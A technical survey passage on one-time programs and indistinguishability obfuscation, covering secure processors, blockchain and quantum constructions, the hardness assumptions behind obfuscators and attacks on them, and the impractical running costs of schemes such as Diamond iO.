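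Secure processors can protect much more than a pair of keys. They run a program in memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The manufacturer gives each processor a signing key, which the processor uses to sign a hash of the code it has loaded, a step called attestation. The vendor's server checks the signature before sending the key that decrypts F. *One-Time Programs made Practical* describes two ways to enforce a single run with such a processor. Either the processor runs the whole program and enforces the limit itself, or it just ensures that the user can enter only one input into a garbled circuit.

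A protected program still has to store its count when the computer is off. If it uses an ordinary disk, the user can restore an earlier version of the disk, so the processor also needs a counter that can only go up. Attestation doesn't cover what comes in from outside, such as a false GPS signal. The vendor also has to trust the manufacturer's keys and chip design, and Green points out that researchers keep breaking one well-known design, Intel's SGX. ("Restrictions built into AI models" discusses such processors for AI.)

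### A public ledger

Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues in *Obfuscation* that blockchains are well suited to supply the state that an obfuscated program can't keep. A blockchain is a public list of entries that many independent computers maintain together.

For the ten-run limit, the customer would post a hash of the input x under their licence number. The program would accept x only with a proof, signed by enough of the ledger's maintainers, that the hash is among the first ten entries for that licence. Restoring an old file doesn't allow any new inputs, because every copy of the program accepts the same ten. The customer can still rerun those ten as often as they like.

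The vendor no longer needs to run a server, but has to trust the maintainers not to sign two conflicting versions of the list. If they did, a customer could use ten inputs on each version. As with signed licences, iO alone isn't enough to prove that F stays hidden, because valid signatures exist for every possible entry.

Criminals could use the same combination. Green describes ransomware that stores the victim's decryption keys in a one-time program, which releases them when given proof that the ledger records a payment. The attacker would never need to contact the infected computer.

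### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, proved that without special hardware, a program stored as a quantum state can be used more than once for nearly every function whose output is fully determined by its input. This is true even though nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one usually changes it.

The attack works without copying the program. The user runs the program on x and reads F(x). Because only one output was possible, reading it doesn't disturb the state, so the user can run the computation backwards to restore the original program and start again with another input. The only exceptions are functions for which one output reveals all the others. For example, if a program adds a secret number to its input, entering 0 reveals the secret, and the user can then compute every other output.

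If the output contains enough randomness, reading it changes the program's quantum state, and the user can't restore it. Digital signatures can work this way because many schemes choose random bits for each signature. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to randomised functions in general.

Their construction uses a secret set A of bit strings and a second set, A⊥, determined by A. The user receives a quantum state that combines all the strings in A. Measuring this state gives a random string from A, or from A⊥ if the user first applies a standard transformation. For a one-bit input x, the accompanying program requires a string from A if x is 0 and from A⊥ if x is 1, and it derives F's random choices from that string. With only one copy of the state, no efficient algorithm can find two valid strings.

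The general proof treats the accompanying program as a perfect black box. For real code, the 2024 paper proves security for certain PRFs, assuming that iO and LWE withstand quantum computers. It also shows that if LWE is hard and fully homomorphic encryption for quantum computations exists, some functions with highly random outputs have no secure one-time program, so no method works for every randomised function.

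Quantum states can also make hardware tokens simpler. In *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2015), the sender encodes random bits in quantum particles, using one of two methods for each particle. To get the first key, the user measures every particle as if it used the first method, and the token checks the results for the particles that did. The second key works the same way with the second method, but measuring for one key destroys the information needed for the other. The token has no memory, so resetting it doesn't help an attacker. It also accepts only ordinary bits, so the user has to measure the particles before querying it and can't run the process backwards. The review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) reports that one-time programs built from memoryless tokens are secure if the number of queries grows at most linearly.

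Experiments have so far produced only imperfect one-time programs. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (2017) demonstrated some that use single photons and sometimes give wrong answers.

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ten-run counter. Its programs use quantum tokens with serial numbers, and nobody can make two working tokens with the same number, not even the person who generates them. Each run uses up the current token and ties the new count to the serial number of the next one, so a user who restores an old count no longer has the token that goes with it. The program's size hardly depends on the number of runs allowed. The proof again assumes a perfect black box. Users can also still undo runs whose output involves no randomness, so the limit would not hold for an ordinary photo filter.

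### Is there a best-possible one-time program?

Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, asked whether one-time programs can have a best-possible version, as ordinary obfuscation does.

Under their definition, a program P implements a randomised function f if its first output on each input has the right probabilities, up to a negligible error. What happens on a second run doesn't matter. A compiler is best-possible if, for every efficient quantum attacker, there is an efficient simulator that does as well with any such P of the same length as the attacker does with the compiled f. The simulator does as well if no efficient quantum test, even one given f, can tell its output from the attacker's.

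The main theorem shows that no such compiler can exist for all randomised functions with a one-bit input, assuming LWE is hard for quantum computers. If one did exist, quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem that has a statistical zero-knowledge proof, which would contradict that assumption. The impossibility also holds when P must match f exactly, although the proof then uses a different assumption, about mathematical objects called group actions.

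The proof can use an encryption scheme with two kinds of public key that no efficient attacker can tell apart. An encryption under a normal key determines the original bit, while under a "lossy" key, encryptions of 0 and 1 look the same even to an attacker with unlimited time. Let f encrypt its input bit under a given key.

The attacker runs the program on one half of an entangled pair of quantum bits, copies the output, runs the program backwards and checks whether the pair is still entangled. With a normal key, the output determines the input bit, so copying it breaks the entanglement and the check fails about half the time.

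With a lossy key, f can be implemented very securely by encrypting a bit once in advance and returning that same result for every input. The copied output then reveals nothing about the input, and the pair survives. A program from a best-possible compiler can't leak more than this implementation does, so it must pass the check too. Compiling f and running the check would therefore reveal whether the key was lossy, which is supposed to be infeasible.

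The 2026 paper gets positive results by comparing the compiler only with "testable" programs, which come with a way to check whether their quantum state has returned to how it started. Known constructions can be put in this form. A compiler is best-possible among testable programs if anything a user can learn from its output could also be learned from a device that answers one query and answers again only if the user has undone the first. The paper constructs such a compiler for all quantum computations, but again using a perfect black box. iO for quantum programs that change with use would be enough to do this with real code, but nobody knows how to build it.

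For functions without randomness, best-possible one-time security is the same as best-possible obfuscation. Every one-time program for such a function allows repeated use, so the best one hides the code but doesn't limit how many times it can be run.

### Updates and old copies

Vendors also want to change programs after selling them. They could obfuscate each new version from scratch, but then every customer would have to download the whole program again. *Patchable Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Ananth, Jain and Sahai, 2017) shows how to send a short patch instead. The patch's size depends on the change and the maximum input length, but not on the size of the program.

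Only the vendor can make patches, because a user who could write their own would use one to remove the check. The security definition compares two programs, each with its own sequence of patches. If the programs are equivalent at the start and after each pair of patches, nobody can tell which obfuscated program and patches they were given. Ananth and colleagues achieve this assuming iO for circuits and a standard encryption assumption, both of which must hold against attacks that take nearly exponential time. The vendor can issue one patch for many customers' copies.

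In outline, the customer has an encrypted version of the program and an obfuscated decryption routine that accepts only versions the vendor has signed. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the customer apply an encrypted patch to the encrypted program. The vendor signs each new encrypted version instead of the patches, because customers could apply signed patches twice or in the wrong order and create programs the vendor never intended.

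This prevents unauthorised versions but doesn't remove old ones. The customer applies the patch on their own computer and can keep a copy of the unpatched version. That copy still has a valid signature, and the decryption routine cannot detect that a newer version exists.

A vendor therefore can't rely on a patch to fix a restriction once people have the program. Suppose the first toy program blocks only input 7, and the vendor later sends a patch that also blocks 6. Anyone who skips the patch can still compute F(6). To make customers update, the vendor has to cut old versions off from something they need, such as an online service, and this works only for features that depend on it.

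## The assumptions on which obfuscators rest

No efficient obfuscator can withstand attackers with unlimited time unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. An obfuscator's security must therefore depend on problems that people believe can't be solved quickly, and a developer who releases obfuscated code relies on those problems staying hard. The problems used have changed several times since 2013, partly because researchers solved some of the earlier ones.

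### Programs as products of matrices

The 2013 candidate obfuscator of Garg, Gentry and colleagues starts with shallow circuits, in which no path from an input to the output passes through many gates. David Barrington showed in the 1980s how to turn such a circuit into a sequence of permutations.

The toy program's check makes a good example. It refuses 6 and 7, the inputs whose top two bits, a and b, are both 1. Lay out three cards in the order 123 and follow four steps:

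1. If a is 1, swap the first two cards.
2. If b is 1, swap the last two cards.
3. If a is 1, swap the first two cards.
4. If b is 1, swap the last two cards.

If a is 0, steps 2 and 4 cancel out, and if b is 0, steps 1 and 3 cancel out, so in either case the cards end in the order 123. If both bits are 1, the order changes to 213, 231, 321 and finally 312. The cards therefore end out of order exactly when the program should refuse.

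We can write each step as a pair of 3×3 matrices, one for each value of the bit. The user picks the matrix that matches the bit from each pair, multiplies the four together and checks whether the product is the identity matrix, which leaves the order of the cards unchanged. Barrington used five cards because the trick can then be nested inside itself, which makes it work for any circuit. A circuit of depth d needs up to 4^d steps, which is about a million for depth 10 and 2^256 for depth 128, so the method suits only shallow circuits.

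Anyone can read the program from these matrices, so the obfuscator disguises them. It picks random invertible matrices R₁, R₂ and R₃ and replaces M₁, M₂, M₃ and M₄ with

M₁R₁, R₁⁻¹M₂R₂, R₂⁻¹M₃R₃ and R₃⁻¹M₄.

The random matrices cancel in the full product. Joe Kilian showed that someone who sees only the disguised matrices for a single input learns nothing from them except their product.

But the user has the matrices for every input, so they can take the matrix for a = 1 in step 1 and the one for a = 0 in step 3. No input corresponds to that combination, and the user can learn something from it that the program's outputs don't reveal. The candidate therefore multiplies the matrices by random numbers, chosen so that the final test works only if the user picks the same value for a bit in every step that uses it.

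It then encodes each matrix entry with a multilinear map. Anyone can add encoded numbers, multiply them a fixed number of times and test whether the final result is zero. No one should be able to do anything else with the encoded numbers.

### From shallow circuits to all circuits

For larger circuits, the developer encrypts the program P twice with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), under two different keys, and releases both copies. The user runs each encrypted copy on an input x and gets two encryptions of P(x). A small obfuscated program then decrypts the first.

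The small program also checks a proof that the user computed both encryptions by running the copies on the same x. Without this check, the user could submit the encryption of P itself and read the code. FHE decryption and the proof check can both be done by shallow circuits, so an obfuscator for shallow circuits is enough.

The security proof uses the two-key argument from the holiday emails to replace P with an equivalent program Q of the same size in one encrypted copy, then the other. When one copy holds P and the other holds Q, the small program behaves identically whichever key it uses, because P and Q give the same answer on every x. iO for shallow circuits therefore hides which key is inside.

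FHE probably can't replace the obfuscator for shallow circuits. In *Lower Bounds on Obfuscation from All-or-Nothing Encryption Primitives*, Garg, Mahmoody and Mohammed prove, under standard complexity assumptions, that no construction can get iO from FHE and several other powerful kinds of encryption if it uses each scheme's algorithms as indivisible units, even if it runs a scheme's own algorithms inside the circuits it gives to that scheme. In these schemes, someone with the right key can read the whole message and everyone else learns nothing, whereas an obfuscated program has to reveal P(x) but not P. Their theorem leaves open whether someone could build iO directly from learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind most of these schemes.

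### How attackers broke the multilinear maps

The multilinear maps turned out to be the weak part. In the first, which Garg, Gentry and Shai Halevi published in 2013, an encoding hides a number by adding a random multiple of a secret value. The zero test produces a small result if the hidden number is 0 and a large one otherwise.

A small result shows that the number is 0, but it also gives the attacker an exact equation involving the map's secrets. In a much simplified example, each successful test returns a fixed secret h multiplied by a random number that changes each time. An attacker who sees 35, 56 and 91 can guess that h is 7, because all three are multiples of 7. Cryptographers call such attacks zeroizing attacks.

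Garg, Mahmoody and Mohammed cite six papers with attacks on the candidate maps. In one, Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry showed that several obfuscators that used the 2013 map do not meet the definition of iO, by finding equivalent programs whose obfuscations an attacker can tell apart.

Some maps remain unbroken. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs*, Montgomery and Patranabis (2025) build iO from a pseudorandom function whose keys anyone can add and multiply without seeing them. A weaker form of this function, which still suffices, can be built from a map that Fermi Ma and Zhandry proposed in 2018. Montgomery and Patranabis know of no break of that map, but few people have tried to find one, compared with the number who have attacked the problems behind ordinary encryption.

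### From functional encryption to obfuscation

Researchers meanwhile reduced the number of multiplications the map had to support, first to a constant. Reducing it to one would let them use a pairing, a kind of map on elliptic curves that cryptographers had used and studied since about 2000. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai reduced it to one in 2020. Their paper, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proves that iO for all polynomial-size circuits exists if four problems are hard enough.

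The obfuscator is built from functional encryption, in which the holder of a master key can issue a separate key for any function f. Someone with the key for f can compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learns nothing else about x.

Two papers from 2015 had shown how to get from there to iO, using a tree like the one in the Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali PRF. The obfuscated program contains one encrypted message, which holds P and an empty input, and a key for each level of the tree. The first key turns this message into two encrypted messages, one holding P and the input 0 and the other P and the input 1. Each later key adds another bit. To run P on 110, the user follows the branch 1, 11, 110 and applies a last key to get P(110).

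The function at each level must contain the encryption algorithm for the next level, so encryption must take much less computation than running the functions. If each level were only twice as large as the one below it, the top of a 128-level tree would be 2^128 times as large as the bottom. The difficult part was building functional encryption that is compact enough.

### The four assumptions

Jain, Lin and Sahai assume that these problems are hard:

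- *Learning with errors (LWE).* The attacker gets many linear equations in secret numbers, and every equation is slightly off. For example, 3s + 5t might equal 57 modulo 101, but the attacker sees 58.
- *Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.* Here most of the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. With 10,000 unknowns, the error rate might be 1%. Anyone could solve 10,000 correct equations, but the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen equations are all correct is about 2 × 10^−44.
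- *A local pseudorandom generator.* Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, say five, and yet the whole output looks random. The output also has to be much longer than the seed, for instance a million bits from a seed of 10,000.
- *The decision linear assumption (DLIN).* This concerns groups with a pairing, in which computing u^x from x is easy but going back is hard. Given u, v, w, u^x and v^y, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell w^(x+y) from a random element.

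The pairing lets the user multiply two hidden numbers, but not three. Computing one output of a local generator that reads five seed bits may require multiplying all five. The obfuscator therefore publishes the seed encrypted under LPN, and the user can do most of the generator's arithmetic on the published numbers. The rest involves products of the LPN secrets. There are far fewer secrets than seed bits, so the obfuscator can compute many of these products in advance, leaving the user only one more multiplication, which the pairing allows.

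The LPN errors make a few of the generator's outputs wrong, so the obfuscator has to supply corrections. Nearly all the corrections are zero, so they can be stored compactly. A 1,000×1,000 table of corrections with five non-zero entries can be written as the product of a 1,000×5 matrix and a 5×1,000 matrix. Together these contain 10,000 numbers instead of a million, and recombining them takes one multiplication of hidden numbers, which the pairing allows.

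In the original construction, the user carries out the main computation under LWE-based encryption, and the generator's output masks the errors that decryption would otherwise reveal. Later work removed the need to assume LWE. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) lists the three remaining assumptions as DLIN, LPN over large fields, and either local generators or a sparse version of LPN.

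All three problems existed before anyone used them for obfuscation, so there is much better evidence that they are hard than that a new multilinear map is secure. But the security proof needs all three, so a good attack on any one would leave the obfuscator without a proof.

### The search for an obfuscator that resists quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break DLIN. An attacker could use Shor's algorithm to find x, y and the exponent of the third element, then check whether x and y add up to that exponent. Every obfuscator in this line of research uses a pairing, so none would be safe.

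Researchers would most like to build iO from LWE alone, since nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for LWE. So far, they have reduced this to a smaller problem. Hsieh and colleagues explain that, if LWE holds, building iO requires only an obfuscator for programs whose full table of outputs is short enough to write down. This obfuscator may take as long as writing the table would, but its output must be substantially shorter than the table.

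In most of the lattice-based candidates, the developer encrypts the program homomorphically, and the user computes an encrypted table of its outputs. The developer also supplies a short hint that lets the user decrypt this table. The new assumption is that the LWE-based encryption remains secure even when the attacker has the hint.

That assumption has failed repeatedly:

| Assumption | Weak point | What researchers found |
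|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness security | The hint reveals random choices made during encryption | Counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | The user can compute combinations of the secret errors | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | The hint involves LWE secrets | Attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | The user can compute combinations of the secret errors | Counterexample |

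Unlike an attack, which breaks the assumption itself, a counterexample breaks it only for a particular way of filling in its details. Hsieh and colleagues found the last counterexample themselves. Obfuscating only programs whose outputs look random is an easier goal, but it had been based on private-coin evasive LWE, so it too lost its support.

Their replacement is circular security with random opening (CRO). Encryption uses random choices, and anyone who learns them can open the ciphertext, which means repeating the encryption to confirm what it contains. In their scheme, the user can compute certain encryptions of 0 from the published data, and the hint is a randomly chosen opening of them. CRO is the assumption that nobody can distinguish the published data and the hint from random data with a matching hint.

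The advantage over evasive LWE is that the equations hold exactly. An attacker using the hints in evasive LWE can compute the same quantity in two ways and get, say, 5,021 and 5,024. The difference of 3 is a combination of secret errors, and the attack exploited differences like this. With an opening, both calculations give 5,021. Hsieh and colleagues also prove that the hints look random on their own, so an attacker would have to combine them with the published data in some cleverer way. The researchers know of no such method outside contrived examples.

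Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) had a similar idea in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*. They choose the hints from a public bell-shaped distribution, requiring only that decryption give the right answer, so the hints are about as random as they can be. To produce such hints efficiently, they need matrices with a trapdoor that lets its owner explain the same LWE equations with a different secret. They prove this part secure under the NTRU assumption, which is roughly that the quotient of two polynomials with small coefficients looks random. The obfuscator also needs a new assumption, Equivocal LWE, and they point out where other researchers might try to attack it.

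In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (2025), Branco, Jain and Srinivasan look for a smaller problem to solve instead of a new assumption about hints. They prove that an obfuscator for PRFs is enough to build one for all circuits, provided LWE and the PRF obfuscator both withstand quantum attacks that take nearly exponential time. The PRF obfuscator only has to meet an average-case version of iO. The earlier theorems against black-box obfuscation of PRFs don't rule out such an obfuscator, because iO is a weaker requirement. Nobody has yet built one from LWE.

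Diamond iO is a faster construction, but it relies on assumptions that Vitalik Buterin calls "much 'braver' and more untested" in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026). In August 2026, Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh still found no construction of post-quantum iO from well-studied assumptions, and they described the assumptions about hints as ad hoc (*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*). After four failures in a few years, a developer has little reason to rely on CRO or Equivocal LWE to protect a restriction until many more people have tried to break them.

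### Why the proofs need subexponential hardness

Jain, Lin and Sahai need a stronger assumption than the usual one that no polynomial-time algorithm solves their four problems. The usual assumption gives them functional encryption that stays secure however many keys the attacker collects, but not iO. They need the stronger one for the last step, where the tree has a leaf for every input, or 2^n leaves for n-bit inputs. The proof changes P into Q one leaf at a time, and the small errors from these changes add up.

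For a total error of 2^−100, each change may contribute at most 2^−(n+100). The developer can reach this bound by using larger instances of the underlying problems, but only if the problems get harder quickly enough as they grow. Subexponential hardness means that, for some constant ε > 0, attackers running for time 2^(λ^ε) succeed with probability at most about 2^−(λ^ε), where λ is the security parameter.

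If the inputs have 10,000 bits and ε is 1/2, λ has to be 10,100², or about 100 million, ignoring constants. That is huge, but it grows only polynomially with the input length. An ordinary negligible error might shrink only as fast as 2^−(log λ)², with logarithms to base 2, and λ would then have to exceed 2^100.

A proof that merely uses iO may avoid this loss. The proof for a PRF with one blocked input changes the program only a few times, so ordinary security of the obfuscator is enough. But the known way of building that obfuscator from well-studied problems still needs subexponential hardness.

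There is a general reason to expect any faster proof to be difficult. Such a proof would give an efficient procedure for solving, say, LWE with the help of any attacker who can tell O(P) from O(Q). Suppose P and Q differ on one secret input. An attacker who knows this input can easily tell O(P) from O(Q), which doesn't violate iO, because iO promises nothing for programs that aren't equivalent. If the procedure can't detect that the programs differ, it will use this attacker to solve LWE efficiently, which is assumed to be impossible. So the procedure has to be able to detect the difference, and for general programs the only known way may take about 2^n steps.

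### Programs with a short proof of equivalence

This difficulty disappears if P and Q come with a short proof that they are equivalent, because no such proof exists for programs that differ. In 2022, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin used this idea to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length. Their security guarantee covers pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in Cook's theory PV, a system of arithmetic for reasoning with polynomial-time computations. Their construction still relies on subexponentially secure iO for circuits.

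Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, replaced that ingredient with iO with only polynomial security, plus other standard assumptions. Earlier proofs changed an obfuscated program one input at a time, but theirs can change the behaviour of an obfuscated randomised program on all inputs at once. Their proof uses function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys. Neither key alone reveals the function, but on every input the two keys' outputs add up to the function's value.

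This fits many built-in restrictions, since a developer who designs the stripped program E usually knows why it is equivalent to R. With the punctured PRF, the two are equivalent because the seeds in E lead to the same permitted outputs as the key does. That argument is short however many inputs there are, and it seems PV can express it.

The password argument replaces the stored value t with a random string u. R and E are then equivalent if no password w gives G(w) = u. This is almost certainly true, but for an ordinary generator nobody knows how to write a short proof of it for a particular u, so the new method doesn't obviously cover restrictions that a password can lift.

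### Assumptions that a referee can test

Cryptographers prefer falsifiable assumptions. Barhoush and colleagues call an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game between an attacker and an efficient referee who can decide whether the attacker has won. LWE is falsifiable because the referee can hand over either real LWE equations or random numbers and check whether the attacker guesses which it received.

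The security of iO itself is not falsifiable in this sense. An attacker might produce P and Q and correctly identify which one the referee obfuscated, but the referee would also have to check that P and Q are equivalent, and there is no efficient way to do that in general. Dujmovic and colleagues show that their construction also works with an efficiently falsifiable variant of iO.

Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO for ordinary programs from falsifiable assumptions. Programs for quantum computers seem to be different. Barhoush and colleagues prove that no security proof in a large class can base iO for quantum circuits on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false. Their theorem applies even if the obfuscator only has to handle circuits that reject every input.

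The method is to describe two attackers. The first has unlimited time and breaks the scheme. The second is efficient and only imitates the first, but no efficient algorithm that uses them in the permitted way can tell them apart. A security proof of the permitted type would turn the first attacker into a way of winning the referee's game. It would do the same with the second, so an efficient algorithm would win the game and the assumption would be false.

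The result covers only proofs that query the attacker in a restricted way, and only obfuscators that output ordinary bits rather than quantum states. It also depends on an unproved conjecture about which quantum claims a prover can establish in a two-message conversation over an ordinary channel.

Barhoush and colleagues explain that their technique can't work for ordinary programs, even against quantum attackers. It therefore remains open whether post-quantum iO for ordinary programs can be built from standard assumptions, which is the question that matters most for released software.

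### Attacks discovered after the release

The assumptions have to hold for as long as the restriction matters, because customers keep their copies and the developer can't recall them. A pairing-based obfuscator is therefore unsuitable if a quantum computer is expected within the restriction's useful life. For a feature locked with a password, lockable obfuscation is safer in this respect, since it needs only LWE.

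Results from the autumn of 2026 show that new attacks can affect these assumptions in different ways. On 26 October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-CNF formulas with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. The new algorithm is no threat in practice, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

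Other researchers used the same ideas against cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written mostly by ChatGPT, derives an attack on certain forms of LWE that takes about 2^(N/√log N) steps, where N measures the size of the problem. A group in Bochum published a classical subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

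Despite the name, a subexponential attack doesn't necessarily contradict an assumption of subexponential hardness. The table gives some running times for N = 2^20, ignoring constants:

| Number of steps | As a power of 2 |
|---|---|
| 2^N | 2^1,048,576 |
| 2^(N/√log N) | about 2^234,000 |
| 2^√N | 2^1,024 |
| N^(log N) | 2^400 |

An assumption with ε = 1/2 requires only that attacks take more than about 2^√N steps, and the attack on LWE is still far slower than that. The elliptic-curve result changes less for pairings than one might expect, because a pairing has always let attackers move the discrete logarithm problem from the curve into a finite field, where subexponential algorithms have existed for decades.

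In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm with roughly the running time in the last row of the table. It solves some problems on structured lattices, including certain versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. These versions use matrices with a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes encryption faster. For the problems it solves, the algorithm contradicts subexponential hardness against quantum computers for every ε.

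CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, stresses that the attack is far from practical and would need vastly more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the current US standards. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG regards as meaningful evidence for their security. This is good news for obfuscation because the constructions of Jain, Lin and Sahai and of Hsieh and colleagues use unstructured LWE.

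The result may matter more for Cini and colleagues' obfuscator, which uses NTRU. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists an NTRU-based signature standard among those whose security needs reassessment. Whether the algorithm affects the obfuscator depends on the obfuscator's ring and parameters.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, some of which rest on structured relatives of LWE. They did not say whether pairings, LPN or local generators are affected, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect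 the obfuscator of Jain, Lin and Sahai.

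## Running costs and the weaker methods in use

Even if the assumptions hold, provably secure obfuscators still require too much computation to run on useful programs. The amount of computation is polynomial, as the definition requires, but the polynomial is enormous. Vendors therefore rely on older ways of scrambling code, which have no proof of security.

### The tenth power of the security parameter

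Vitalik Buterin estimates in *Obfuscation* that the running time of the most rigorous schemes is somewhere above λ^10, where λ is the security parameter. For λ = 100, λ^10 is 10^20 steps, which would take about 3,200 years on a processor that does a billion steps a second. For λ = 120, it would take about six times as long.

These schemes must really take far more than λ^10 operations. With λ at 100, λ^10 is 10^20 simple operations, which a large supercomputer does in a couple of minutes, so a scheme that needed only that many would already be usable. But Vitalik Buterin also says that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. At a billion operations a second, the universe's age so far amounts to about 4 × 10^26 operations, four million times λ^10. An exponent of 13.3 or large constant factors would account for the difference.

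Obfuscated programs take a lot of computation to run because the encryption is nested. Each layer has to run the layer below it as a program, and the user repeats the whole process for every bit of the input, working with multi-megabyte values. Buterin thinks an obfuscated program that took a day to run on a powerful graphics processor would be fast enough for many interesting applications.

### Obfuscating only the last step

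Smaller systems may be possible because only part of the computation has to be obfuscated. In the method that Garg and colleagues used to extend obfuscation from shallow circuits to all circuits, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) does the main computation, and the obfuscated part only checks a proof and decrypts the result. Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi rely on this in *MachinaIO*, the proposal for their project at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain.

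The obfuscated part hardly grows with the size of the developer's program. It is about the same size for a photo filter with a billion gates as for a licence check with a thousand, although the filter takes much longer to run under FHE. Progress on FHE and short proofs, which many companies want for other reasons, therefore also reduces the computation that obfuscation requires.

The difficulty then becomes the length of the input. The obfuscated part takes the proof as an input, and proofs in the lattice-based systems that suit this purpose are more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, long. In June 2025, the project's implementation could handle only a few input bits.

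The security proof also requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2^L for L input bits. Suegami and Bottazzi plan to ignore this requirement until they have a production-level application, because smaller parameters don't automatically make an attack possible. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a developer who used the smaller parameters would be relying on the absence of known attacks.

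Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, propose obfuscating a single general-purpose program once and using it for any number of applications, so developers might not each have to obfuscate a program of their own. Several parties could carry out the obfuscation together, and it would be secure if at least one of them were honest. The proposal still needs practical ways to prove that an FHE computation was correct and to check that proof inside the obfuscated program.

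### How Diamond iO enters the input

In the standard construction of iO from functional encryption, the user has to run an encryption inside a decryption for every input bit. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces this recursion with matrix multiplication.

In a version of the scheme with single numbers, the encoding of a bit x is s × (A − x) plus a small error, where s is secret and A is public. Given encodings of a gate's inputs, anyone who knows the bits can compute an encoding of its output. The developer encrypts the program with FHE and supplies encodings of the encrypted program and of the FHE key. The user runs the FHE computation on these encodings, decrypts the result with the encoded key, and removes a remaining mask with a correction the developer published. The correction fits only one circuit, so it doesn't help a user who has computed something else.

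The user also needs encodings of their own input. For 64-bit inputs, the developer can't prepare a set for each of the 2^64 possible inputs in advance. The developer also can't publish encodings of both 0 and 1 under the same secret, because subtracting one from the other would reveal the secret. For example, working modulo 101 with secret s = 7 and A = 40, and leaving out the errors, the encoding of 0 is 7 × 40 = 280, which reduces to 78, and the encoding of 1 is 7 × 39 = 273, which reduces to 71. Subtracting 71 from 78 gives 7, which is s.

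Diamond iO avoids this by giving each input a different secret. If the secret is 7 for the input 0 and 12 for the input 1, the encodings are 78 and 64, and their difference is 14, which is not either secret. With longer inputs, each bit selects one of two secret matrices, and the product of the selected matrices is the input's secret. The developer publishes two matrices per bit, and the user multiplies a starting vector by the one that matches each bit in turn. For 64-bit inputs, 128 published matrices can therefore produce the encodings for all 2^64 inputs.

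Lockable obfuscation uses a similar chain of matrices. As Vitalik Buterin explains, attempts to run whole programs through such a chain turned out to be insecure, and Diamond iO uses one only to enter the input.

The scheme directly obfuscates only programs whose outputs look random. To obfuscate an ordinary program P, the developer masks its output with a hash of the input. If P(x) is 1011 and the hash is 0110, the obfuscated program outputs 1101, and the user computes the same hash to remove the mask and recover 1011. The security proof for this step assumes an idealised hash function.

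### What Diamond iO assumes

Diamond iO relies on learning with errors (LWE) and two further assumptions about LWE. Hsieh and colleagues found a counterexample to one of them, private-coin evasive LWE. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, argues that rounding certain values, or fixing the scheme's pseudorandom function to an honestly designed one, can prevent the known attacks. These fixes address only those attacks, and the general assumption no longer offers much support for the scheme's security.

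The other assumption, all-product LWE, is new. It holds if the encodings for all the inputs look random together, even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. Suegami tried to derive this from ordinary LWE and succeeded only for the chain of matrices. For the encodings, the usual argument would need a separate public matrix for each input, and the scheme has only one. The 2026 revision explains why a known attack on related schemes doesn't apply, which is useful evidence, though it comes from the people who proposed the assumption.

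### Estimated and measured costs

Suegami and colleagues estimate that replacing the recursion with a matrix step makes that part of the work at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times as fast. The whole program speeds up much less, because the user still has to perform the functional decryption, which takes so long that the matrix step accounts for less than 10^−31 per cent of the new running time. If both figures are close to these bounds, the old recursion took only about 330 times as long as the entire new evaluation.

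The same percentage shows roughly how slow the new evaluation still is. If the matrix step took one nanosecond, evaluation would take more than 10^24 seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. A billion processors sharing the work perfectly would still need about 30 million years. Buterin calls Diamond iO's running time "planetary" rather than galactic, which seems too optimistic for the case estimated here.

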